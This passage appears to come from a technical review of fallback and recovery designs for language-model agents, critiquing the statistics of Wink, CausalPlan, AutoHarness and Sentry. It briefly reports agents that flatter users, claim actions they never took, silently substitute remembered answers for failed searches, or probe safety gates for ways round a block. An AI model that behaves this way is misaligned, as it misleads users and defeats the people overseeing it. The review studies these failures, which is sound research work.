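Even the ranking of complaints on Reddit is a poor guide to how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered them. The share of users who had encountered a failure was almost uncorrelated with its frequency on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). For example, 13 of 16 people had encountered an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, but this made up only 1.3% of the complaints. The survey estimates are also rough, since only 14 to 17 people judged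 each failure. The Reddit sample is more useful as a catalogue of which failures happen and what they look like.

Production logs can show what share of agent runs go wrong. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a random sample of nearly 43,000 runs of a coding agent at Meta over five weeks. A language model classified each run and found at least one of four problems in 29.2% of them.

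| Problem | Share of all runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated tool-call failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Nanda and colleagues required the classifier to have a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the runs it flagged may have been fine. It also missed an unknown number of bad runs.

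Opus 4.5, the later of the two Claude models, followed instructions better but got into more loops, and its tool calls failed at practically the same rate. Engineers may have given the two models different work, which could explain some of the difference. Complaints on Reddit changed in a similar way. Over 18 months, the share about agents that didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time rose. If this pattern holds for later models, designers will have less need for fallbacks for ignored instructions and more need for triggers that detect a lack of progress.

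### Working designs

A designer has to settle much before a simple scoring rule can replace a model. In Chowdhury and Li's grid system, for example, the fallback formula given earlier leaves the weights to the operator, and they give no values for them.

The choice matters because the formula adds terms in different units, such as restored load and the number of critical loads. Suppose plan A restores 3 megawatts of weighted load and one critical load, plan B restores 2.5 megawatts and two critical loads, and neither violates a limit. With both weights set to 1, plan B wins by 4.5 to 4. If somebody enters the load in kilowatts without changing the weights, plan A wins by 3,001 to 2,502. An operator would want to find such a mistake before the first outage in which the model fails, but can't if the fallback never runs in testing.

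The fallback also depends on a separate formula that shortlists actions before the model sees them. The formula gives weights of 0.40 to load restored at once, 0.25 to load that the action brings within reach, and 0.35 to critical loads. If the model's plans are unusable, the fallback builds new ones from the same shortlist, so it can't recover a good action that the formula left out.

*AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartphone agent that uses a fallback to make a faster method safer to try. The agent runs on GPT-4o and normally operates the phone with five basic actions, including tapping, swiping and typing. After each task, the model looks for repeated sequences in its history, such as tapping the search box, typing and tapping the search button, and stores them as shortcuts. When the agent later recognises the same elements on a screen, it can run the whole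 sequence without reasoning about each step. If the conditions for a shortcut don't hold, or the phone responds unexpectedly, the agent returns to basic actions.

Like Sha's slow sorting program, this fallback gives up speed but not ability, because every shortcut consists of basic actions. Unlike Sha's program, it carries no guarantee. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, with five runs of each, the agent succeeded 70.8% of the time with basic actions alone and 71.4% with shortcuts, a difference of one or two runs out of 250. Shortcuts cut the average number of steps from 9.1 to 5.7 and nearly halved the amount of text the model processed. The similar success rates might mean that the fallback rescued many failed shortcuts or that few shortcuts failed, and Jiang and colleagues give no fallback rate that would show which. A shortcut that fails halfway may leave the phone on the wrong screen or with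 text in the wrong field, and the basic actions then have to start from there.

Some failures require human help. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, built a system in which one robot picks up rubbish in a room and another carries it away. After each action, the harness sends the language model, OpenAI's o3, a success or failure result. If the action failed, the model can try again or use a "help" command to describe the problem to a remote operator. The operator takes control of the robot, does the work and reports the result in a sentence or two. The model uses this report to plan the next step. Without it, the model might send the robot to fetch a bottle that the operator has already moved.

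Twelve participants used the system in three ways, each for up to 25 minutes with six pieces of rubbish in the room.

| Condition | Mean pieces collected | Easy objects | Hard objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robots that can ask for help | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Participant controls the robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Unlike the designs above, this one was tested in a comparison relevant to its fallback, and its gain over the autonomous robots was statistically significant. But those robots were a weak baseline, because they typically searched for the same object repeatedly, sometimes after dropping it without detecting the drop, and never delivered a piece. A simple limit on repetition might have saved some of these runs without a person's help.

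The difference between the assisted robots and full remote control wasn't significant, but twelve participants are too few to conclude that the two are equally good. Everyone also completed the conditions in the same order, starting with full remote control, so participants had practised before the assisted condition. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the operator's physical help from that of the report to the model. Handing over also caused failures. Some participants responded to a request with written advice when they needed to take control, and some made the robots collide while placing an object in the box.

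### When the fallback is silent

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) notes that after a tool fails, the model may abandon the task, ask the user what to do, or rely on what it learned in training. In the last case, the model replaces the missing result itself, and the fallback is silent if the answer doesn't mention it.

In one of their example tasks, an agent must search the web for known security flaws in an operating system's core software. If the search fails and the model lists the flaws it remembers, the answer looks like a search result but can't include any flaw that became public after the model's training. An administrator who was told that the search failed would search again, but may leave the computer unprotected after reading a plausible list. The log still records the failed search, but a benchmark that grades only the final answer will count it as a success if the model happens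 to remember correctly.

The web agents that turned to Google when stuck did something similar. They sometimes took the information from a different website than the one in the task. If the task is to find a shop's opening time, for example, a time from an outdated directory looks just like one from the shop's own page.

KAIJU is designed to prevent such substitutions by not letting the model that talks to the user decide what to do when a tool call fails. An ordinary program runs the planned tool calls. If one fails, a separate model call reads the error and proposes different parameters, another tool, or skipping the step. The failed step stays in the record, linked to its replacement, so anyone who reads the record can see the substitution. Another model call then judges whether the agent has gathered enough evidence to answer. If the system skips the search, however, the user still depends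 on that last call to detect the missing evidence.

KAIJU also hides from the model whether a tool broke or a safety gate blocked the action, because a model that was told about the block could probe the gate for weaknesses. Hiding this has a drawback that Guerin and Guerin don't weigh against the benefit when they introduce the design. A model that mistakes a block for a broken tool has good reason to try another way to get the same result, so the gate must detect that attempt too. Ray's experiments, described above, showed that an agent's reaction to a block can lead to new violations.

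Silent fallbacks are one reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work. In the Reddit sample, 10.3% of the complaints were about agents that reported actions they never took. Mittal and colleagues recommend that interfaces show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays. A harness could also attach a list of failed and replaced tool calls to each answer. This would take almost no extra work, because the harness already records those calls.

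### Recovery rates without a comparison group

Meta's coding agents provide the best field evidence on a fallback, and also show how misleading a recovery rate can be. In the Wink system, a second model reads the agent's record every few steps while the agent keeps working. If it detects one of the four problems in the production sample, the harness adds advice to the agent's next prompt, such as to stop reading a file that hasn't changed. The engineer doesn't see this advice. The agent then chooses its next action as usual, so Wink is a form of retry with advice.

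Nanda and colleagues used a language model to judge 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. A run counted as a recovery if the next 15 steps showed that the problem had gone away and the agent was making progress. By this standard, agents recovered in 91% of the runs with one intervention and 79% of those with several.

Some of these agents would have recovered without the advice. Nanda and colleagues saw cases in which the agent had already corrected itself when the advice arrived. Separating runs with one intervention from runs with several also makes the first group look better, because a run in which the first piece of advice fails is likely to receive a second and be counted in the other group.

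They also ran two comparisons on live traffic. In one, the detector ran on two random sets of runs, but the agent received advice in only one set. The detector found a problem in 18.6% of its checks without advice and 15.1% with it, a drop of about a fifth. The reported p-value of 0.00003 was calculated as if some 8,000 checks were independent, although they came from only 1,470 runs. If all the checks within a run always agreed, the p-value would be about 0.08, so the correct value lies somewhere between the two.

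The other comparison was a 15-day A/B test, in which half of the traffic had Wink and half did not.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | 5.29% → 5.07% | 0.0096 |
| Text processed per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These averages include the many sessions in which Wink did nothing. If the whole effect came from the roughly 30% of sessions that had a problem, and those sessions needed as many engineer interventions as the others, the reduction in them would be about 14%. If they needed more, as seems likely, the reduction would be smaller. Either reduction would be useful at Meta's scale, but both are far below 91%. None of the four measures shows whether the finished code was better.

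A team that has only its own logs can make a similar comparison by withholding the fallback at a small random share of triggers and recording what happens next. The difference in outcomes estimates how much the fallback adds each time it runs, which can't be estimated from logged recoveries alone. Withholding the fallback is reasonable when the agent is rereading a file, but not when it is about to send a payment that its instructions forbid. For errors of that kind, the team has to run the comparison in a simulation or a test environment.

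## The backup action in CausalPlan, tested in a cooking game

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model agent's scores in a simulated kitchen with and without a backup action based on another player's recorded games. The agent scored 7% more with the backup. The test was too small to show that the backup caused the difference, but the rule behind the backup is simple enough to work through by hand.

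### The game and the agent

The cooking game is Overcooked-AI, a research version of a video game in which two cooks make onion soup together. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. There are five kitchens. Cramped Room has one pot and so little space that the cooks easily block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass onions and dishes across a counter.

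The agent controls one cook, and a partner it has never played with controls the other. The usual partners are five programs that learned the game by trial and error, called SP, PBT, FCP, MEP and COLE after their training methods. The score depends on both cooks, so the same agent can do well with one partner and badly with another.

CausalPlan modifies *ProAgent*, an earlier agent by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023). ProAgent's model analyses the scene, predicts what the partner will do and picks an action such as "put onion in pot". A checking module then tests whether the cook can carry it out. If not, the module prompts the model to go through the action's preconditions, find the one that failed and plan again. ProAgent also has a crude backup action. When the model has no clear goal, the program that steers the cook moves the cook at random, which sometimes frees two cooks who are blocking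 each other.

When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the checking module, the success rate over 100 steps dropped to 20%. They don't say what it dropped from, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced ProAgent's planning step and kept the rest of the system. They used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters instead of GPT-3.5, which ProAgent used for its published scores. The open models cost less to run but are more prone to invalid actions. Nguyen and colleagues justify the backup action by arguing that a model that keeps generating invalid actions may do so again when prompted to replan.

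### Turning recorded play into scores

The backup needs a table of scores, which Nguyen and colleagues learned from 200,000 steps of play by MEP, one of the five trained programs. They described each step with yes-or-no features. Cramped Room has 21 features, of which 14 describe the state, such as "the pot contains two onions" or "the other cook holds a dish", and seven describe the previous action. Most steps in the game are walking, so they relabelled each walking step with the last meaningful action before it. A typical stretch of the record is then "pick up onion, pick up onion, pick up onion, put onion in pot".

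For each of the seven actions, a small neural network learns to predict whether the player will take it next. The network receives only the features that a set of adjustable switches lets through. Training alternates between improving the networks and adjusting the switches, with a small penalty for each switch that stays open. After 500,000 rounds, each switch has a value between 0 and 1, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as the probability that the feature influences the action. These values form a matrix with seven rows and 21 columns.

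A causal graph cannot contain loops, so CausalPlan doesn't let an action influence itself, and if two actions influence each other, it sets the smaller weight to zero. This suits the game badly, because cooks repeatedly pick up an onion and put it in the pot. The matrix can keep the link from picking up to putting in, or the reverse, but not both. The state features make up for some of this loss. For example, "empty hands" has a weight of 0.9 for "pick up onion".

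The word "causal" can mislead because the graph describes what influenced the recorded player's choices, not what the actions do to the kitchen. A weight measures only whether a feature matters, not in which direction, so a feature that reliably stops the player from taking an action could have a high weight and raise that action's score.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true graph, given enough data and several assumptions, including that the record omits no relevant cause. Even then, the graph would describe one player's habits. The weight from "pick up onion" to "put onion in pot" was 0.6 in MEP's record, but 0 when they recorded Llama-8B playing in the same kitchen.

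### How CausalPlan chooses an action

At each decision, a first prompt asks for an analysis of the scene, and a second prompt, which includes the analysis, asks for the next action. The harness samples several answers to the second prompt. If at least one is in the action set, it gives each of the listed actions a combined score:

p_f = γ·p_a + (1 − γ)·p_c

Here p_a is the probability the model assigned to the action, p_c is the causal score from the matrix, and γ, which was 0.5 in almost all tests, sets the weight given to p_a. The harness converts the combined scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. It then merges different spellings of the same action and draws one action at random.

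If none of the sampled answers is in the action set, the backup takes over. It computes p_c for every action on the list and takes the highest. The causal score of an action is the sum of its weights for all features that are true at that moment:

p_c(action) = Σ weight(feature, action)

Nguyen and colleagues published a simplified graph of the weights for Cramped Room. Suppose the cook has just picked up an onion and the pot contains two. In this graph, "put onion in pot" gets 0.6 from "pick up onion" and 0.9 from "pot with two onions", for a score of 1.5. "Place onion on counter" gets 0.5 from "pick up onion". With these weights, the backup puts the third onion in the pot, which is the right move. The full matrix has more weights, for instance for what the other cook is holding.

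A score of 1.5 can't be a probability, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the scores that way. This doesn't affect the backup, which only uses the highest score, but it matters more when the harness mixes the scores with the model's probabilities. If the model gives 80% to the counter and 20% to the pot, and γ is 0.5, the combined scores are 0.65 for the counter and 0.85 for the pot. The softmax turns these into 45% and 55%.

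The softmax also flattens the model's own probabilities. If γ is 1, so that the causal scores don't count, a model that gives one action a 99% probability and another 1% takes the second 27% of the time, whereas the backup involves no such randomness.

### What the backup rule doesn't check

The backup always returns an action from the list, but the rule doesn't test whether the cook can carry it out. In an example based on the published weights, the cook has just picked up an onion, and the soup in the only pot is finished.

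| Action | From "pick up onion" | From "pot finished" | Sum | Can the cook do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill dish with soup | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No, the cook is holding an onion |
| Put onion in pot | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No, the pot is full |
| Place onion on counter | 0.5 | not given | at least 0.5 | Yes |

On these weights alone, the backup picks an impossible action. The weights for what the cook is holding may well correct this in the full matrix, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. Checking preconditions before taking the maximum would rule out impossible actions, and ProAgent already has such a check.

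CausalPlan keeps ProAgent's checking module, which could still reject an impossible backup action. The agent might then be stuck, because the backup offers only one action. It selects that action using the current state and the last action the cook carried out, and a rejection changes neither. The backup will therefore pick the same action again unless the partner changes the state or the model proposes a usable action. Taking the next-highest-scoring action after a rejection would avoid this.

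Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matrix's weights are hard to interpret, especially those from the other cook's state. They argue that these weights do little harm as long as the model doesn't propose the affected actions. This argument applies to the mixing step but not to the backup, which considers every action on the list when the model has proposed nothing usable.

The backup also runs only when none of the sampled answers is on the list. "Put onion in pot" is on the list, so it doesn't trigger the backup even when the agent's hands are empty. If 30% of a model's answers were off the list and the answers were independent, five samples would all be off the list only 0.24% of the time. The true rate would be higher because a confused model tends to repeat its mistakes, but sampling more answers still makes the backup run less often.

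### The ablation

Nguyen and colleagues tested the backup in one kitchen, Cramped Room, with one model, Llama-8B. Each version of the agent played with all five partners on three random seeds. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Version | Mean score | Soups per game |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent with its original single prompt | 110.7 ± 12.8 | 5.5 |
| ProAgent with two prompts | 121.3 ± 2.3 | 6.1 |
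| Causal scores, no backup | 141.3 ± 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Causal scores and backup | 150.7 ± 2.3 | 7.5 |

The comparison between the last two rows is fair because, without the backup, the agent presumably falls back on ProAgent's replanning. The difference is 7%, or slightly under half a soup per game.

The causal scores account for 20 of the 40 points between the first row and the last, the second prompt for about 11 and the backup for about 9. Nguyen and colleagues call the gain from the second prompt slight and describe the two prompt versions as nearly identical, yet they treat the smaller gain from the backup as evidence of the backup's significance. Both gains might be real, or neither might be, but they should be judged by the same standard.

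They also write that CausalPlan without the backup beats the two-prompt version by 27%. By their own table it is 16%. The gain over the single-prompt version is 28%, so they may have compared the wrong rows. (The two-prompt row has a small error of its own, since its five partner scores average 120.0.)

With the second prompt, the agents also use a second model. To save time, Nguyen and colleagues had Command R write the analysis that Llama-8B then reads. Command R has 35 billion parameters, more than four times as many as Llama-8B. This doesn't affect the comparison with and without the backup, because both versions use Command R, but it does affect any comparison with the original ProAgent.

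A stronger model made more difference than all three changes together. In the same kitchen and role, ProAgent scored 194.2 with GPT-3.5, 83 points more than with Llama-8B.

### Could the gain be chance?

With three seeds per version, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(12.9²/3 + 2.3²/3) ≈ 7.6

The difference of 9.3 points is about 1.2 standard errors. With so few seeds, it would have to be about four standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.33, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −21 to +40 points. The data are therefore compatible with the backup having any effect from one fewer soup per game to two more.

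The published figures also reveal the totals behind them, because every soup is worth exactly 20 points. Assuming one game per partner and seed, which fits all the standard deviations for these two versions, the agent delivered these totals in its sets of five games:

| Version | Soups in each set of five games | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Without backup | 33, 34, 39 | 106 |
| With backup | 37, 38, 38 | 113 |

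The agents with and without the backup differed by only seven soups in 15 games, and the best set came from the agent without it. Of the 20 ways to divide the six totals into two groups of three, eight produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.4. Even if every set with the backup had beaten every set without it, the p-value would have been 0.1 (two of the 20 divisions), so three seeds per agent were too few for this test to settle the question.

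An experiment would need roughly 17 to 38 seeds per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 9 points, depending on how much results vary between seeds. At 15 minutes per game, using 38 seeds would take about 95 hours of computing. Most laboratories could run that, so a later study could test for a gain of this size.

### Does the backup make the agent more predictable?

The standard deviation falls from 12.9 to 2.3 with the backup, but it is also 2.3 in the two-prompt version, which has neither the backup nor the causal scores. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that the backup makes results more predictable. If anything, the results for individual partners suggest that it makes them less predictable.

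| Partner | Without backup | With backup | Change in soups over three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 113.3 ± 23.1 | 126.7 ± 30.6 | +2 |
| PBT | 146.7 ± 46.2 | 133.3 ± 30.5 | −2 |
| FCP | 160.0 ± 34.6 | 160.0 ± 40.0 | 0 |
| MEP | 133.3 ± 11.5 | 166.7 ± 41.6 | +5 |
| COLE | 153.3 ± 23.1 | 166.7 ± 23.1 | +2 |

The spread grew with three partners, shrank with one and stayed the same with the last. If single games vary this much and independently of each other, the average of five games should vary by about 15 points from seed to seed. It varied by only 2.3 because good games with some partners happened to coincide with bad games with others. A person playing one game with this agent would find it no more predictable than before.

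Five of the seven extra soups came from games with MEP, the program whose recorded play produced the matrix. The agent did worse with PBT. The matrix may suit a partner that plays the same way as MEP, but with three games per version, the gain with MEP could easily be chance.

### The quality of the recorded play

MEP averaged 178.0 points in Cramped Room over both roles, compared with 150.7 for the Llama-8B agent that learned from records of MEP's play. Most designers who need a backup action have no expert player to record, and those who do could consider using that player instead of the language-model agent.

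Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried a matrix learned from 200,000 steps of Llama-8B's own play. The complete system then scored 125.3 ± 30.7, which they count as an improvement over the 110.7 scored by ProAgent with one prompt. The gain over the two-prompt version, which shares the other changes, is four points, or a fifth of a soup. The 25-point gap between the two matrices isn't statistically significant either, again because there are only three seeds. Still, a backup learned from a weak player is plausibly weak too, and the missing link between picking up an onion and putting it in the pot is an example of how this can happen.

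### Results for the whole system

The evidence that CausalPlan as a whole helps is much stronger than the evidence that its backup action does. Nguyen and colleagues tested four models in all five kitchens, with and without CausalPlan. With it, the average score across the 20 cases rose from 97 to 117 points, a gain of about one soup per game. The mean score rose in 18 cases, stayed the same in one and fell in one, a pattern that is hard to explain by chance.

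Some of this gain has other sources, though. For Llama-8B in Cramped Room, the "without" score comes from the single-prompt ProAgent, so the gain also reflects the second prompt and the help from the larger model. Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted γ only where CausalPlan initially did badly, which slightly favours it. Since they ran the ablation in only one of the 20 cases, the share of the average gain that comes from the backup is unknown.

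CausalPlan makes the game slower to run. The time for a 400-step game rose from about 5 minutes to 15 with the two smallest models, from 16 to 41 with the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 40 to 68 with the 70-billion one. Little of the extra time can come from the backup, which only adds up a few numbers from a table. Learning the matrix took another three hours, but this is needed only once per kitchen because all the models can share it.

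Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the backup fired, which is the most useful number missing from their study. If it fired once per game, each use added about half a soup, and the rule rescues the agent very well. If it fired 50 times per game, each use added about a hundredth of a soup, and the designer should first find out why the model fails so often. If it hardly ever fired, the seven extra soups are noise.

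### A later test by other researchers

The figures above come from the August 2025 version. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a May 2026 revision, then under review at a journal, against ProAgent in all five kitchens and both roles. They used the five usual partners and a sixth that imitates human players.

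CausalPlan was slightly ahead in eight of the ten combinations. Its average was 144.4 points and ProAgent's was 142.3, a difference of about a tenth of the points for one soup. In Cramped Room the gap was two to four points, compared with 40 in the original ablation.

One likely reason is a stronger model. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o for their own agent, and in their test ProAgent scored about 170 in Cramped Room, far above its 110.7 with Llama-8B. A backup action can add little when the language model seldom proposes an invalid action, as the simple model of average gains predicts.

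Better models still haven't mastered this kind of game. In *DuoCook* (2026), a newer test in which a model controls both cooks and works partly from images, five models completed between 7.5% and 35.0% of orders across 20 kitchens. Each model played each kitchen only once, so the ranking is rough. Valid but badly timed actions may have caused some missed orders.

The agent that Zhang, Liang and colleagues designed uses a rule-based policy for the whole game rather than as a backup. The language model writes a set of if-then rules and revises them over ten rounds based on how they perform. The agent then plays by these rules without the model, and an ordinary program checks whether each action is feasible. This agent averaged 153.6 points, beat CausalPlan in nine of the ten combinations and cut the time per decision by 97% relative to the average of the two older agents. It was fast enough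 to play with people, whereas Zhang, Liang and colleagues left ProAgent out of their human test because it replied too slowly. In a game with seven actions and a few dozen features, a policy good enough to be a backup may also be able to play by itself.

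## Experiments that check and repair invalid actions

The agents in the cooking game relied on a list of actions and a precondition check, both written by people. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such a check for each of 145 text games. The team, at Google DeepMind, started with the example of a chess competition in which illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model.

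### A model that writes its own legality check

For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two Python functions. One proposes a random legal move, and the other checks whether a given move is legal on a given board. During play, the model chooses a move and the legality check tests it. If the check rejects the move, the harness falls back to prompting the model again, with a warning that the move was illegal.

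The first draft of the code is often wrong, so the harness searches for a better one. It keeps a tree of programs, each a revision of the program above it. In each round it picks one to revise by Thompson sampling, a method that favours programs with a higher share of moves accepted by the game but still sometimes picks rarely tried ones.

The harness runs the program in ten copies of the game until it makes an illegal move, crashes or reaches 1,000 steps. It then sends up to five of the failures back to the model with error messages. If the game rejected a move that the check had accepted, the model revises both the check and the function that proposed the move. If the check had also rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposed it. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out. In the 32 games that Lou and colleagues later used to compare agents, the search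 took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

In fresh test runs, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games, even though Lou and colleagues had removed the lists of valid moves that some of the games print. When the language model played, some moves were still illegal in 7 of 16 one-player games, up to 3.4% in a sliding-tile puzzle. The model may have made kinds of mistakes that the code never made in training, or the harness may have stopped retrying at some point.

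The 100% score also doesn't count false alarms, in which a check rejects a legal move. Lou and colleagues describe no correction for such a check, and the search doesn't penalise it. A chess check that wrongly forbade castling could still score 100%. The agent could retry with a different move, so the error would do fairly little harm, but the agent would have to play without castling.

### Where the gain came from

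Over the 16 one-player games, with 20 matches of each, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average reward of 0.673 without the harness and 0.745 with it. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.707 without a harness. Grouping the games by how often the bare model moved legally shows where the harness helped:

| Games | Legal moves without harness | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
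| Rush Hour | 82% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Six other games | 85–97% | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Eight remaining games | over 99% | 0.761 | 0.772 |

Two games account for two-thirds of the total gain, and the eight games with hardly any illegal moves account for almost none. This pattern is better evidence than the average alone that the check works by preventing illegal moves. Results for single games are noisy, though. In a slot-machine game where 99.8% of moves were already legal, the reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 with the harness, presumably by chance.

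In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, the small model with its harness won 56.3% of matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% against the same small model without a harness. Lou and colleagues didn't give the larger model a harness, although some of its moves were illegal (19% in Minesweeper, for example). The results show that a check can make up for a model's smaller size, but a check might have helped the larger model as well.

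### Whose skill a score measures

Lou and colleagues also tested agents that used no language model during play. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that chose every move, and the search now rewarded programs for good results as well as legal moves. After an average of 89 rounds of search, these programs averaged a reward of 0.870 in the one-player games. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, a much larger model that newer ones have since surpassed, averaged 0.844.

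The programs' lead depends on Peg Jump, where 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal. Without that game, GPT-5.2 would have been slightly ahead. The programs did better in three games, GPT-5.2 did better in five, and they tied in eight. GPT-5.2 also had no practice, whereas the search had tuned each program to its game. But the programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

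Such a program would make a very good backup action, but it would make models hard to compare because scores would reflect the backup's play, and a worse model could score higher by triggering it more often. If a harness used the Peg Jump program, which solves that game every time, whenever a model proposed an illegal move, a model that produced only gibberish would trigger the backup at every step. It would score a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.429 for GPT-5.2 playing by itself.

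A buyer may not mind, since the buyer gets the whole system. But a developer who has to choose a model, or decide whether to pay for one at all, needs to know which part earned the score. A few control runs would tell:

| Control run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model with ordinary error messages | What the agent achieves without the fallback |
| Random legal action after each rejected proposal | The value of staying in the game |
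| Random legal action at every step | How much of the score requires no skill |
| Backup at every step | The backup's own skill |

If a random legal action works as well as the designed backup, the backup's only benefit is that it is legal. The language model adds nothing if the backup alone performs as well as the full system.

Lou and colleagues report the first of these runs, and their model-free programs are close to the last. They did not report a run with random legal moves, although each harness already contains a function that proposes them. Tang and colleagues' tree search without a model, described earlier, was a control of this kind.

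### Repairing loops as well as invalid actions

*Sentry*, from Stanford University in October 2026, handles both invalid actions and unproductive loops of valid ones. Code can detect an invalid action such as an illegal chess move, but an agent in an online shop can repeat valid searches until it runs out of steps. At each step, Sentry first checks whether the environment could execute the proposed action. If not, it shows the model the invalid action, the error and the required format, and asks for only a corrected action.

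If the action is valid, a language model checks the last five steps for a lack of progress, such as repeated searches or stopping too early, and for reasoning that the observations don't support, such as an invented tool result. If the detector finds a failure, Sentry adds a diagnosis and advice to the agent's next prompt. The advice can include up to five lessons from earlier recoveries, such as changing one search term if the same query keeps returning irrelevant products. Ten steps later, the verifier judges whether the agent has recovered, and Sentry stores a new lesson only if it has.

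The Stanford team compared Sentry with four other systems, all in versions adapted to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B:

- AgentGuard warns the agent when fixed limits are exceeded, such as three identical actions in a row without progress. The original, which Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposed, learns a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour and verifies it at runtime.
- AgentFixer checks each proposed action and asks for at most one new version per step. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, used their fifteen checks mainly to diagnose logs and help developers improve prompts.
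- AgentForesight has a model audit every action before execution. The original, in *AgentForesight* (2026), depends on a 7-billion-parameter auditor trained for the job, but the Stanford team used the untrained Qwen model.
- Wink, the system from Meta, looks for problems every five actions and adds advice.

The benchmarks were WebShop, a simulated shop; AppWorld, a set of simulated apps; SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs; and Mind2Web Replay, a set of recorded websites. SWE-bench Lite had 50 tasks, and the others had 100 each. The table shows averages over five runs.

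| System | WebShop reward | AppWorld checks passed | SWE-bench Lite bugs fixed | Mind2Web Replay steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% | 42.0% |
| AgentGuard | 0.258 | 25.1% | 22% | 45.0% |
| AgentForesight | 0.168 | 24.2% | 24% | 43.0% |
| AgentFixer | 0.171 | 26.7% | 22% | 68.7% |
| Wink | 0.264 | 27.6% | 18% | 37.0% |
| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% | 73.6% |

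Sentry ranks first throughout the table, but the table is only weak evidence that it is better than the original versions of the other systems. The audit model in AgentForesight intervened only 15 times in 100 WebShop tasks, and Wink intervened four times on SWE-bench Lite. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent fixed five more of the 50 bugs with Sentry than it did alone.

WebShop gives partial credit for buying a roughly suitable product, though a customer might prefer no purchase to the wrong one. With Sentry, the number of tasks that ended in a purchase rose from 23 to 79 out of 100, but fully correct purchases rose only from 6 to 14, and the average reward per purchase fell from about 0.74 to 0.59. Most of Sentry's gain on WebShop came from getting the agent to buy something. A fixed backup rule, such as buying the best product seen so far when few steps remain, might achieve much of this, but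 the Stanford team didn't test one.

Another way Mind2Web Replay favours repair is that a wrong click leaves the page unchanged, and the agent can try again with feedback based on the correct answer. On a live website, the click might already have submitted a form. AgentFixer, which only asks for revised actions, achieved about 84% of Sentry's gain on Mind2Web Replay.

### What the invalid-action repair contributes

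The Stanford team removed parts of Sentry one at a time on two benchmarks. Without the repair of invalid actions, the score fell by 36.5% on WebShop and 19.0% on AppWorld. These figures don't tell a designer what the repair would add to a plain agent. That answer comes from the version that lacks the advice and keeps only the repair:

| Version | WebShop reward | AppWorld checks passed |
|---|---|---|
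| Agent alone | 0.170 | 25.6% |
| With invalid-action repair only | 0.272 | 26.9% |
| With advice only | 0.297 | 31.2% |
| With both | 0.468 | 38.5% |

On WebShop, the repair raises the plain agent's score by 60%. On AppWorld, it adds 1.3 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs, but removing it from the full system lowers the score by 7.3 points. The repair and the advice evidently help each other. A plausible reason is that the agent can't benefit from good advice if its next action is malformed, and correcting that action doesn't help much if the agent then keeps repeating the same steps. A fallback that adds little to one agent may therefore help another much more.

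The experiment's limit on reply length may have caused some of the failures that needed repair. The agent could write only 384 tokens per reply, or roughly 300 words. If it was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the reply contained no action. The repair prompt would fix this problem because it asks for the action alone, but a higher limit would fix it too.

Developers can also prevent some invalid actions by correcting an agent's prompts before it runs. Mulian and colleagues, at IBM, attributed about 38% of task failures in production to replies that the next program couldn't parse. They used their checks to find contradictory examples and inconsistent variable names in an agent's prompts, then corrected them. On 204 web tasks, average success rose from 41% to 45% with GPT-4o, from 32% to 35% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 30% to 34% with Mistral Medium. Better prompts add no model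 calls when the agent runs, but a fallback would still have to handle the remaining errors.

### Would the agent have recovered anyway?

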